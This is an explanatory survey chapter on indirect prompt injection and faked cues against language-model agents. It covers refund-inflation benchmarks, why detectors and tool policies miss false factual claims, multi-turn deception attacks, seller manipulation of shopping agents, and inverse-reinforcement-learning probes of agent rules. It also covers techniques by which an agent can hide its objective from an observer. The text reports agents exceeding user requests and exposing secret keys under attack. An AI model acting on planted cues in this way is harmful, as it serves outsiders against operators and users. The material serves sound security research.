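A language-model agent reads its operator's instructions and other people's emails, web pages and documents as one stream of text, so an outsider can steer it by leaving text where the agent will read it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. This section concerns the *indirect* kind, which reaches the agent through material it looks up during a task. Whether a planted solution file or a false entry in an error log counts as prompt injection depends on the definition, which also affects what developers test for and what their defences try to catch.

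### Commands, claims and authority

Prompt injection is usually defined as an instruction hidden in data, such as a line on a web page that orders a visiting agent to send money somewhere. A filter that looks for text that reads like an order is not a sufficient defence, because the wording of an order doesn't reveal whether it is an attack, as Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*. One member of the team went through all 45 planted tasks in two standard benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and found for each an ordinary situation in which a real user might ask for the same thing. For example, a house buyer with a daily transfer limit might move $30,000 in amounts under $10,000, even though this looks like an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Siu and colleagues therefore define the violation as acting on a command from someone whom the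 agent's operator has not authorised to give commands.

That definition still leaves out most faked cues, because a false statement is not a command. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, November 2026) extended it from commands to any attempt to influence a decision that the source has no authority to determine. In the paper's main example, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item on an online marketplace. The operator tells the agent to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer claims $1,074.99 in written evidence. Buyers may submit evidence, and the agent has to read it, but they have no authority over the amount. The false figure is therefore an injection whether the buyer words it as an order or as a fact.

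Three conditions make this precise:

1. The attacker controls something the agent reads while doing its task, and writes it using only what a person in that role would know, or makes it up.
2. The operator's request either settles the decision or names a record or procedure that settles it, and the attacker wants a different result.
3. Accepting the content would cause a harm that the researchers specified beforehand.

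The second condition sets this definition apart from earlier ones and was the hardest to apply, because even people with time to study a case sometimes disagree about who has authority over what. Two annotators checked 111 draft cases and agreed on this condition in 84.7% of them, compared with 92.8% for the first and 98.2% for the third.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, reserves "prompt injection" for instructions and calls false or misleading information an *attack by content*. For example, if a dishonest airline ticket website tells visiting agents to ignore cheaper competitors, that is a prompt injection. If another promises to refund 90% of the price after three days and never does, that is an attack by content. The false refund promise may not count as prompt injection under the authority-based definition, because a seller is normally the authority on its own refund terms.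 The promise is a lie under both definitions, but they classify it differently.

The choice of term matters less than what each definition leads people to test. A filter that catches instructions will score well on a benchmark of planted instructions, but that score is weak evidence of how the filter will handle a false total.

### Six ways to inflate one refund

To find out how much existing tests miss, Zhang and colleagues wrote attacks that all aim at the same harm but give the agent different reasons to cause it. They borrowed the list of reasons from a standard mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. In that model an agent's choice depends on its goal, its rule for choosing, what it expects to happen, what it can do, what its observations mean and what state the world is in. An outsider can supply a false version of any of these:

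| Target | What the agent must settle | What the buyer's evidence asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Which outcome to pursue | The agent should pay $1,074.99 |
| Decision rule | Which rule governs the choice | Policy adds a $175 repair cost to refunds for damaged goods |
| Consequences | What an action will lead to | Any smaller refund will set off a chargeback |
| Available actions | Which options exist | The system can't process less than $1,074.99 |
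| Reading of an observation | What a displayed value means | The $899.99 on the record leaves out a $175 repair allowance |
| Current state | What is true now | The authorised total is already $1,074.99 |

Only the first of these amounts to an order. The last two are faked cues about facts, like a false alarm. If the authorised total really were $1,074.99, paying it would be right. The agent keeps to its task, uses the right tool and pays the right person, but it pays the wrong amount.

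### What the defences caught

The benchmark has 90 cases in three simulated workplaces: a company's office software, an open-source code repository and an online marketplace. The attackers are legitimate participants, such as vendors, code contributors, buyers and sellers, who can write only in their own documents. Each target had up to three versions of an attack, and 1,343 single-target attacks remained after the team discarded those that failed its checks. Another 90 attacks combined several targets. The team tested five models on all of these attacks: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

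The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the five models, with no defence and with three of the seven defences the team tried. The "all" column includes the combined attacks, and the last column gives the share of tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Defence | Objective | Rule | Consequences | Actions | Observation | State | All | Tasks completed |
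|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 21.2 | 13.7 | 19.0 | 12.4 | 18.6 | 17.0 | 95.3 |
| Detector (DRIFT's isolator) | 2.4 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 6.6 | 98.0 |
| Tool policy (Progent) | 12.4 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 17.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 | 15.4 | 74.9 |
| Provenance tracking (CaMeL) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13.3 |

Without a defence, about one attack in six worked, with success rates ranging from 11.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% against DeepSeek V3.1. False claims about rules, available actions and the current state worked more often on average than plain orders. With only 90 cases, though, the difference is clearly more than chance just for claims about rules, which beat orders by 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.4). The intervals for the other two types of claim include zero.

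The differences are much larger once the detector is running. It uses a language model to find and remove retrieved passages that conflict with the user's request. An order to pay a particular sum stands out as an insertion, but a sentence about what a displayed figure includes reads like ordinary dispute evidence and does not conflict with a request to resolve the dispute. In tests on GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the detector completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the objective, but only 26% to 34% of those on observations and the current state. Attacks of the latter two kinds that got through were about as persuasive as with no defence. The same gap appeared when the researchers reworded the attacks to evade a separate detector, so the original phrasing is not the only cause.

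The tool policy, Progent, fails for another reason. It has a language model write rules about which tools the agent may use for a given request and what values it may pass to them. But an agent that settles refund disputes needs the refund tool, and nobody knows the right amount until the agent has read the records. A rule that allows any plausible refund will also allow the inflated one. Progent blocked 5 of the 64 harmful calls that GLM-5 attempted and 3 of the 52 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its overall effect on attacks was hard to distinguish from zero, and agents using it completed about a fifth fewer of their ordinary tasks.

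CaMeL records where each value came from and accepts amounts or recipients only from trusted fields. It stopped nearly all attacks, but it also stopped the agents from completing most of their legitimate work. Its low attack success rate may partly reflect how seldom the agents got far enough to do harm.

A written reminder in the system prompt, naming the authoritative sources in each workplace, worked surprisingly well. Attack success fell to 8.9%, and to 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with almost no loss of ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues warn that this result probably overstates how well the method works, because the reminder contains the principle they used to build the cases.

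In one marketplace case, a buyer sought a refund for a second-hand camera that was advertised as taking 20 frames a second but measured 8.2 in the buyer's test. The platform's policy treats such measurements as objective evidence, however either party describes them. An order to reject the refund, planted in the seller's evidence, worked on none of the five models. An invented report that a service centre had tested the camera and found nothing wrong worked on three. An elaborate attack on the buyer's testing methods that combined several targets also worked on none. These results come from a single case with one run per model, and the false report was one of twelve single-target attacks in it, most of which failed on nearly every model.

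The agents were also less likely to warn about false facts. When GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted an attack, they nearly always cited the source the user had named. They flagged manipulation most often when the planted text targeted the objective, and least often when it misstated an observation or the current state. An operator who relies on these warnings would therefore get fewer of them for the attacks that the detector also tends to miss.

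These percentages don't measure how likely a real outsider is to succeed. The benchmark's attackers don't know the user's exact request, but the researchers paired each attack with a task that leads the agent to the decision the attack targets. A vendor who plants a false figure in a real document can't be sure that any agent will consult it when making that decision.

### False premises and earned trust

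Two other studies from November 2026 gave the attacker more than one chance to set up the deception. In *Conartist*, Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built an attacking program that first plants a plausible falsehood, then uses it to make a harmful action seem necessary. The program revises its story based on how the agent reacts. In one trial an agent refused to run a file-deleting script, then ran it after a false error report made the script look like a repair.

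The team tested agents in 576 simulated situations, with up to three attempts at each. The attack succeeded in 32.12% of situations against the model Qwen3.5-Plus, and in 17% to 23% against three other models. A single direct order never worked on any of the four. In another 24 tests on a copy of Reddit, where the agent worked by looking at the screen, the attack succeeded against Qwen3.5-Plus 66.67% of the time.

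These agents often noticed something suspicious and investigated, but that did not always help. Of the 185 successful attacks on Qwen3.5-Plus in the larger test, 144 got past the agent's own security checks. Sometimes the check itself caused the harm, as when one agent opened a table of secret access keys while investigating an invented problem with some payments.

Most of this success depended on knowledge that an ordinary outsider lacks. When Rong and colleagues stopped their program from revising its false premises, its success rate fell to 1.91%. The rate was 3.65% when they changed the goal of the user's task and hid the agent's reactions from the attacker, and 2.78% with a randomly chosen task. The 32% figure is a better guide to how often a well-informed attacker can succeed than to how often a stranger will.

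In *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a fake website first gave a coding agent five pieces of genuine advice, each of which the agent could check. It then described an unauthorised action, such as signing a document for an outside company or deleting data, as the next required step. The team combined eight kinds of office task with seven kinds of harm to make 56 scenarios, and counted an attack as successful if either of two attempts worked. The average success rate across three coding agents was 71.4%.

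The earlier advice made the final request much more likely to succeed. Against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the same request succeeded in 25.0% of scenarios with no earlier help and 85.7% after five helpful answers. For another agent, ZCode, the figure rose from 37.5% to 67.9%. But earned trust was not enough by itself. When the researchers kept the advice but removed the website's appeal to official-sounding rules, success against Codex dropped to 12.5%, lower than with the full request and no advice.

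A record of good advice is also a cue. A site that has been right five times about how to connect two programs will probably be right the sixth time, and an agent that learns this during a task is learning something useful. But that record is no evidence that the site has the authority to commit a company to a contract. The authority-based definition separates a source's reliability on a subject from the right to decide what the operator should do.

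Xu and colleagues turned that separation into a check. Before a sensitive action, the agent must confirm that the action came from the user or a system rule, that there is no safe way to reach the goal without it, and that a table of permissions allows it. The check cut the attack's success rate to zero on both agents tested, and they completed every task. However, the test favored the check, because the researchers designed every scenario to include a safe route and the attacker did not try to get around the check. A company would also have to first write down which actions are sensitive and who may approve them.

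### A place among the "agent traps"

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, covers a wider range of attacks and sorts them by what they target. Some exploit the agent's perception, for instance through commands that people can't see on a web page. Others target its reasoning, its memory and learning, or its actions. The last two classes target the way many agents interact and the person who supervises them.

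Of the six versions of the refund claim, the order to pay $1,074.99 is an explicit command and belongs with attacks on action. The other five are closer to what the paper calls *semantic manipulation*, which corrupts reasoning "without issuing overt commands". If the same false total were in a reference library that the agent searches, it would count as *knowledge poisoning*, an attack on memory. The attacks by Rong's team cross from reasoning to action, and five pieces of true advice do not fit clearly into any class until the harmful request arrives.

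Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that their classes overlap and describe the traps aimed at groups of agents and at human supervisors as more theoretical than the rest. Franklin later wrote on X that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. These statements are compatible, since a small demonstration may show that an attack is possible long before anyone encounters it in practice. The taxonomy's main limitation for faked cues is that it doesn't account for authority. Flattering product copy can count as an attack on reasoning even when it comes from the seller, who is entitled to describe the product.

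### When the agent cannot check

An agent can respect a source's authority only if it knows what that authority is. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay only if the approval is real, but the email looks the same either way.

There is an informal argument that no fixed policy can be both safe and useful. An attacker can falsely claim any facts that would make an action appropriate. A policy that accepts such claims can be exploited, while one that rejects them also refuses people who are telling the truth.

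One experiment used 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to act, while the other only invited a reply. Two widely used injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors saw only the email and not the user's request, so the result mostly confirms that the email alone didn't contain the information they needed.

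The agents often went beyond the user's request even when an email made no false claim of permission. When the user wanted only a summary, an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of those that didn't. With a version of the model trained to resist prompt injection, the rates were 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim raised the reply rate by only a few percentage points.

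The argument is strongest for an agent that must decide at once, using only the information it already has. Many agents could look up the approval, ask the head of department or hold the payment for a day, though each of these takes time and some approvals leave no record. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the user state in the request what settles the matter, and they note that cases without such a statement may still be prompt injection. Their agents could therefore find the right answer, which made their task easier than the one Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian have in mind, but about one attack in six still worked.

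The authority-based definition can still be correct, just as a cheque is forged even if the cashier can't tell. But because it depends on records the agent can't see, it is more useful to an investigator afterwards than to the agent at the time.

Checking a source's authority also doesn't catch lies the source tells within its own domain. Suppose the operator asks only what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund, and the buyer has invented the damage. The buyer is the designated source, so the lie is *misinformation*, not injection, under the definition Zhang and colleagues use. Exposing the lie usually requires independent evidence, which is why Schlichtkrull wants agents to borrow methods from automated fact-checking.

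Schlichtkrull tested 19 models in 60 scenarios and measured how often each passed a misleading document on to the user. The rates ranged from 61.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 98.3% for several others. For every model, adding a fact-check lowered the rate, and a warning about the source lowered it further. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 90.0% to 45.0% with the fact-check, 25.0% with the warning and 6.7% with both. The measure counts only the attacks that succeed, so a model that rejected every document would get a perfect score.

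Some faked cues are neither prompt injection nor misinformation. A forged log entry is false, like the buyer's total, but an outsider can also cause real errors by sending requests that fail. The operator's own monitoring system, which the maintenance agent is supposed to trust, then reports those errors accurately and within its authority. Checks for false reports or exceeded authority would therefore let the cue through.

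## How can an outsider work out which cues an agent responds to?

An outsider who sends failing requests to a server gains nothing unless they know roughly what the maintenance agent does when errors accumulate. How they can find out depends on their access. Anyone can guess from the agent's job. Someone who can observe the agent's behaviour can infer a rule from it, and someone who can also choose the agent's inputs can run experiments. Someone with a copy of the model can examine its internals.

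### Guessing from the job

An outsider can infer a lot about which cues an agent responds to just from knowing its job. A maintenance agent would be useless if it ignored errors, and so would a refund agent if it ignored evidence of damage.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, tested how well such general knowledge works against agents that recommend products. They wrote 600 shopping requests for things like baby monitors and office chairs, and collected candidate products and web sources for each. They then picked products that suited the request less than the best candidate did, or that failed one of the request's requirements, and had a language model rewrite one source that the seller controlled. The 22 types of rewrite combined seven basic techniques, such as claiming that the product meets a requirement it fails, leaving out a limitation, or presenting the seller's own page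 as an independent buyer's guide.

The most effective type of rewriting raised by 83.2 percentage points the share of cases in which the flawed product reached the agent's top three. Asking the agent to check important claims against all its sources before ranking reduced the effect by up to 39.2 points, but the agent still did worse than with no rewriting. Unlike most sellers, the rewriting model knew the customer's request and exactly where the product fell short, though a seller of office chairs can probably guess what most people want from one.

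It is much harder to guess how strong a cue must be or how much it counts relative to others. An outsider can't learn from the job description how many errors it takes for the maintenance agent to restart a server, or whether the agent gives more weight to errors or slow responses.

### Inferring a rule from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates a reward from observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary training. It has benign uses, such as teaching a robot by demonstration, but *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) raises the concern that poachers could watch where forest rangers patrol and work out where the animals are.

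Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses a test from economics that checks whether a shopper's purchases at changing prices are consistent with stable preferences. In Krishnamurthy's version, a radar takes the shopper's place, and a drone manoeuvres and observes how the radar responds.

The test works on the maintenance agent too. Suppose the agent spends all its time checking two servers, A and B. An outsider can make checks on either server take longer by sending it extra traffic, and can see how many checks each server gets.

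| Hour | Minutes per check of A | Minutes per check of B | Checks of A | Checks of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 50 | 5 |

In hour 2, the agent could have repeated its hour 1 mix of 25 and 10 in 25 + 20 = 45 minutes, with time to spare. So if it always values extra checks, it must prefer 50 and 5 to 25 and 10. Its choice in hour 1 doesn't contradict this, because 50 and 5 would then have taken 105 minutes.

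Now suppose the agent had made 10 checks of A and 25 of B in hour 2. No stable preference would fit this behaviour, because in each hour the agent could have completed the other hour's mix of checks in only 45 minutes but chose a different mix.

*Afriat's theorem* extends this reasoning to any number of observations. Write α_k for the costs in hour k and β_k for the agent's choice. The agent's behaviour fits the maximisation of some utility if and only if there are numbers φ_k, and positive numbers λ_k, that satisfy the following for every pair of hours k and s:

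φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k × α_k·(β_s − β_k)

Here φ_k is the utility of what the agent chose in hour k, and α_k·(β_s − β_k) is the extra time that the choice from hour s would have taken at hour k's costs. For the agent in the table, the inequalities are

φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ 45λ₁

φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −15λ₂

With φ₁ = 0 and both λs equal to 1, any φ₂ between 15 and 45 satisfies both inequalities. For the agent with no stable preference, the 45 becomes −15. Adding the inequalities then gives 0 ≤ −15(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. A computer can check thousands of such inequalities with standard methods.

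The range from 15 to 45 also shows why nobody can recover the agent's utility exactly. Each value gives a different utility function that fits everything the outsider saw. Rescaling a utility function, or changing it in any other way that keeps the order of outcomes, also leaves the agent's choices unchanged. More observations narrow the range but never leave only one possible function.

An outsider who only wants to exploit the agent doesn't need to know which utility is right. Suppose that in hour 3 every check takes 1.5 minutes on either server, so the agent can make 40. The utility with φ₂ = 20 predicts 30 checks of A, and the one with φ₂ = 30 predicts 35, but no utility that fits the table predicts 20 or fewer. The hour 1 mix of 25 checks of A and 10 of B would now take only 52.5 minutes, so the agent must prefer whatever it picks to that mix. It could also have made 20 checks of each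 in hour 1 but chose 25 and 10, so picking 20 of each now would contradict that choice. The outsider can therefore count on server A getting more checks than server B, whatever the agent actually values.

Watching an agent in ordinary conditions may not reveal which cue it responds to. In ordinary CoinRun levels the coin is always at the right end, so a spectator could never tell an agent that seeks the coin from one that just runs right. The outsider has to wait for a situation that separates the cue from its target, or create one, as Krishnamurthy's drone does and two amateur traders in Norway did.

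### The traders who read a robot

Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, the day traders named in Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*, made money from an automated trading program run by the broker Timber Hill between November 2007 and March 2008. They did not know each other and had spotted the same weakness in the program separately.

*HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), a judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, describes what two men noticed about a trading program. The program offered to buy and sell shares that few people traded, and it earned the difference between its two prices. After every trade it moved both prices, no matter how few shares had changed hands. A trader could therefore buy a large block, raise the price with a series of small purchases, and sell the block back for more. The method also worked in reverse, but it had to be finished within minutes, before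 another trader disturbed the pattern. The men's gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner.

"After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age. Neither man needed to know what Timber Hill was trying to maximise. The program treated a purchase as a sign of demand, and a very small purchase produced that sign cheaply. A programmer wrote this rule, so the proxy the men exploited was not learned through training.

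The courts disagreed about whether this was a crime. In October 2010, Oslo District Court convicted both men, gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days, and ordered 165,000 and 105,000 kroner confiscated. According to slides from Finanstilsynet (2010), Norway's financial regulator, the court noted that the men knew they were dealing with a machine and had set out to mislead it. They were charged, however, with misleading the market as a whole. An appeal court acquitted them in October 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two on 2 May 2012.

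All five Supreme Court judges agreed that the trades fitted the legal definition of market manipulation, because they gave misleading signals about demand and produced artificial prices. The majority acquitted anyway, with some doubt, on the general principle that criminal law should not apply to conduct that its wording covers but lawmakers did not mean to punish. The men had traded openly and on a small scale, and expert witnesses thought the market accepted such behaviour. A company might also sensibly choose a cheap, imperfect program and accept occasional losses to clever opponents as a running cost.

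The two dissenting judges saw no legitimate purpose in creating an artificial price just to profit from it. They also rejected the comparison with beating a bad human trader, because a person would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas the program carried on for months because it could not correct itself and its owners had not noticed. In slides for a talk a month later, *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012), the prosecutor asked whether people were now free to manipulate the market when the other party is a robot. The slides cited the majority's doubts and forthcoming EU rules, so the ruling offers little protection to the next person who tries it.

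### Hiding the rule, and what it costs

Timber Hill's program was easy to figure out partly because it did the same thing every time. An agent that knows somebody is studying it can make its behaviour less revealing by choosing slightly worse actions.

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how to do this at the lowest cost. In their setting the observer's probes determine what the agent wants at each moment, and the observer tries to infer the hidden limits the agent works under, much as one might infer a shopper's budget. Inequalities like Afriat's do the inferring. The agent's true limits satisfy them with some margin ψ, and the larger the margin, the more confident the observer can be. The agent therefore looks for altered limits γ̃_k, as close as possible to its real limits γ_k, that shrink the margin:

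minimise Σ (γ̃_k − γ_k)² so that ψ(altered behaviour) ≤ (1 − η) × ψ(normal behaviour)

The agent then acts as if the altered limits were real. It chooses a value η between 0 and 1, and the higher the value, the further it departs from its optimal behaviour. At η = 0 it behaves normally, and at η = 1 its true limits no longer pass the observer's test at all. In the paper's example, a radar that hides its limits this way gets a poorer signal.

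Making an agent act more randomly doesn't necessarily hide its reward function. Chirra and colleagues analysed an earlier method that makes an agent as random as possible while keeping its average reward above a chosen floor. They proved that an observer who sees enough of this behaviour can recover a reward function that ranks every possible policy in the same order as the true one. This holds for any floor, as long as the agent does better than chance.

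Suppose an agent randomises among three options worth 2, 1 and 0, picking each with a probability proportional to e^(λ × value). At λ = 1 it picks them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time and earns 1.58 on average. At λ = 0.2 it picks them about 40%, 33% and 27% of the time and earns 1.13, hardly more than the 1.00 it would get from choosing uniformly at random. The agent has then lost most of the benefit of having preferences, but an observer can still rank the options by how often it picks them, after watching for longer than at λ = 1.

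Chirra's team proposes misleading the observer instead. Their agent takes some routes that are bad for it, as though it preferred them, while again keeping its average reward above a set minimum. In their experiments, this concealed the reward better than randomising or adding noise.

These methods protect the agent's objective, which is a weakness when cues are faked. An outsider who wants a server restarted cares whether it restarts, and can send more alarms if the agent answers only 40% of them, while 60% of real faults go unanswered. Keeping the rule secret and carrying out surprise inspections may deter some outsiders, but the agent still responds to the cue.

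### Randomised trials on shopping agents

Shopping agents are unusually easy to experiment on because anyone can often buy access to the language models behind them. A seller who wants to know which cues an agent responds to can build an imitation shop, run the same model in it and vary the listings.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested which cues shopping agents respond to. Their test system, ACES, shows a model a page of eight products in two rows of four and asks it to buy one that would suit a typical person. They used eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and generated 500 random scenarios for each. In every scenario, they shuffled the products' positions, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and added badges such as "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only X Remaining". Because they assigned these changes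 at random, they could separate the effect of a badge from the quality of the product.

They summarised the choices with a *conditional logit model*, a standard tool for studying how people choose among products. It gives each product j a score

U_j = position + badges + b₁ ln(price) + b₂ rating + b₃ ln(number of reviews) + θ_j

where θ_j covers everything else about the product. The probability that the agent buys product j is e^(U_j) divided by the sum of e^(U_k) over all eight products. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best match the agent's actual choices.

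For Claude Sonnet 4, the weight on being in the top row was 1.224. Since e^1.224 ≈ 3.4, moving from the bottom row to the top multiplies a product's odds by about 3.4. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the move raises them to 3.4 to 9, a chance of about 27% if nothing else on the page changes. The other weights convert in the same way:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
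|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | × 3.4 | × 2.8 | × 1.4 |
| First column instead of fourth | × 0.74 | × 3.1 | × 0.77 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | × 2.9 | × 2.2 | × 6.7 |
| "Sponsored" badge | × 0.87 | × 0.78 | × 0.77 |
| "Only X Remaining" badge | no clear effect | no clear effect | × 0.71 |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | × 1.6 | × 2.3 | × 1.7 |

A seller can use the table to estimate how much each cue is worth in price. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a product moved to the top row could cost about twice as much without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it could cost about 17% more. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

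Sellers can't usually choose their place on the page or give themselves a badge, but they do write their own descriptions. In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues had a second AI act for one seller. It was given a picture of the page and each product's share of sales, and it could rewrite only that seller's description. It was told not to invent features. A single rewrite raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But the effect was uneven. One phone case gained 23.6 points, while three quarters of the combinations of product and model showed no statistically significant change.

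The cues a seller identifies this way can stop working as soon as the model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. A seller who had paid for a place in the bottom row would have lost that advantage.

### What a cue is worth to a newer agent

Studies from 2026 find the same kind of sensitivity, though many used older models. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' choices shift substantially and predictably when prices, ratings and persuasive nudges change.

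Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found a flaw in the usual way of measuring such effects. Researchers generally show an agent two equivalent products, attach a cue to one and count how often it wins. But once a cue wins nearly every time, the count can't show whether a different cue is stronger still. The team therefore raised the price of the product with the cue until the agent chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point is the cue's *price-equivalent*:

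PE = the smallest premium g at which the share choosing the cued product is ½ or less

The study included 113,472 trials on headphones and coffee machines, using seven older text-generating models, including GPT-4o. In six of the cue conditions, the models chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, so counting wins would have made these cues look equally strong. But their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $100 pair of headphones, the weakest cue is worth $1.60 to a dishonest seller and the strongest $21.40. Measuring one cue on one model took 1,152 short questions, which an ordinary business could easily afford.

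The experiment also shows how a careless outsider could misread an agent's choices. Many models favour whichever product they see first. If an agent always chose the first option and the outsider put the cued product first half the time, the agent would choose the cued product in exactly 50% of trials and would look as if it were carefully weighing the cue against the price.

Results from one set-up don't reliably carry over to another. In trials by Buecheler and colleagues, a sentence saying that only a few items were left helped sell products, but the low-stock badge in ACES had either no effect or a negative one. The wording, the models and the page all differed, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability of choosing each product instead of a written answer. Most cues had little effect on it, but it responded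 to the strongest claims about how many customers had bought a product. An outsider who could query such a model directly would need fewer trials, because a probability carries more information than a single choice.

It can also help an outsider to know how an agent's response to price varies across the price range. *PriceBench* (2026) fits similar models to the choices of agents that make bookings, and compares three possibilities: each extra dollar may deter the agent equally, deter it less as prices rise, or have an effect that varies irregularly between price bands. In the third case, a seller may find a threshold just below which the agent is much more likely to book, or a range where the agent treats a higher price as a sign of quality and the seller can raise the price without losing bookings.

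### Searching against the live system

An outsider who can keep trying things and seeing what works doesn't need a statistical model of the agent. A Go program learned to beat KataGo this way, by playing against copies of it.

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with its rivals on a common test. GEO stands for *generative engine optimisation*, which means editing one's own text so that AI systems rank it higher. The paper tested 15 methods on 729 targets, most of them products, in lists of seven to ten items. Each method could edit only the target's own description. The score was the number of places the target gained, divided by the most places any item could gain in a list of that length. In a list of ten, moving from fifth to third scores 2 ÷ 9, or 0.22.

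Some methods used the full weights of the ranking model, Llama-3.1-8B, to calculate which added text would raise the target's rank. Others used no access to the model and rewrote the description in a style that might rank higher, such as one with more statistics or a more authoritative tone. One method, a tree search, used another model to propose additions, tested them on the deployed ranker, and built on the ones that did best.

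| Method | What the attacker has | Average gain | Targets moved into first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attacks computed from the weights | The model, but not the deployed prompt | 0.013 to 0.031 | 0 to 10% |
| One persuasive addition, no feedback | Nothing | 0.053 | 7% |
| Six best rewriting styles | Nothing | 0.079 to 0.125 | 9 to 22% |
| Tree search | Rankings from the deployed system | 0.179 | 24% |

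The attackers with the most access did worst. Nimase and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, the instructions and layout that the platform puts around the product list. Downloading the model's weights doesn't reveal the platform's prompt, so these attackers had to optimise with a prompt of their own. The text they produced was a string of fragments tuned to that exact context, and it lost most of its effect in a different one. The tree search didn't have the text of the platform's prompt either, but every ranking it got back reflected that prompt.

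The comparison rules out several other explanations for the tree search's advantage. The weight-based attacks also shuffled the products while optimising, so product order doesn't explain the difference. Two of them used more computing time than the tree search, which needed only about 74 rankings per target. The tree search didn't use a more capable model to write its additions, since they came from the same Llama-3.1-8B. That model also wrote the single persuasive additions in the second row, and feedback from the ranker more than tripled its gain.

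The weight-based attackers in the study did not have the deployed prompt and might well have beaten the query-based attackers with it, so the result doesn't show that queries are generally more useful than weights. The tree search's lead over the best rewriting style was also not statistically significant after correcting for the many comparisons, and on GPT-4o-mini the two performed about equally. A seller who writes good product copy but has no access to the ranker may therefore do nearly as well as one who runs a search.

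Scores in this field also depend heavily on whose test is used. Nimase's team scored the same texts from StealthRank, a weight-based attack, in two ways, and found an average gain of 0.25 with its creators' own script and 0.05 with the common test.

Software that looks for unnatural text caught manipulated listings from the weight-based attacks but few others. A second detector, a language model, judged whether each description was written to influence a ranking, using a threshold at which it wrongly flagged 6% of honest descriptions. It flagged 60% of the tree search's additions when Llama wrote them, but only 22% when the larger Qwen2.5-14B did, even though Qwen's additions worked equally well. None of the attacks was designed to fool this judge.

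Outsiders need feedback to search for these cues, and many get very little. A seller may see the ranking within seconds, but an outsider probing a repair agent would have to find out which failed requests appear in its logs, then wait to see whether a server goes down. Each attempt also risks alerting an engineer.

### Looking inside the network

Someone who has the agent's weights could in principle skip the experiments and read its cues from the network itself. An early attempt used one of the maze agents from the goal-misgeneralization experiments, which had learned to look for cheese in a corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found eleven channels, or groups of internal values, that tracked where the cheese was. They could partly redirect the agent towards places with no cheese by changing those values while the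 network ran. They also concluded that the network pursued several goals, depending on the context.

That was a small network with a simple job, and the researchers steered it by changing its internal values directly. An outsider can't do that, and would have to find something in the maze that produces the same values. Knowing which values to aim for would shorten the search, but the weight-based attacks on Llama show that an attack calculated on the model can fail in many ways on the deployed system.

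The weights may be more useful for practice, because an outsider who runs a private copy can make as many attempts as they like without the operator seeing them. Practising on a different model from the one the agent uses can also help. When Nimase's team gave other rankers the additions that the tree search had found using Llama, the average gain was 0.160 on Qwen2.5-14B and 0.187 on Mistral-7B, about the same as on Llama. On GPT-4o-mini, whose weights are not public, it was 0.096.

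## What happens when outsiders fake the signs of a fault?

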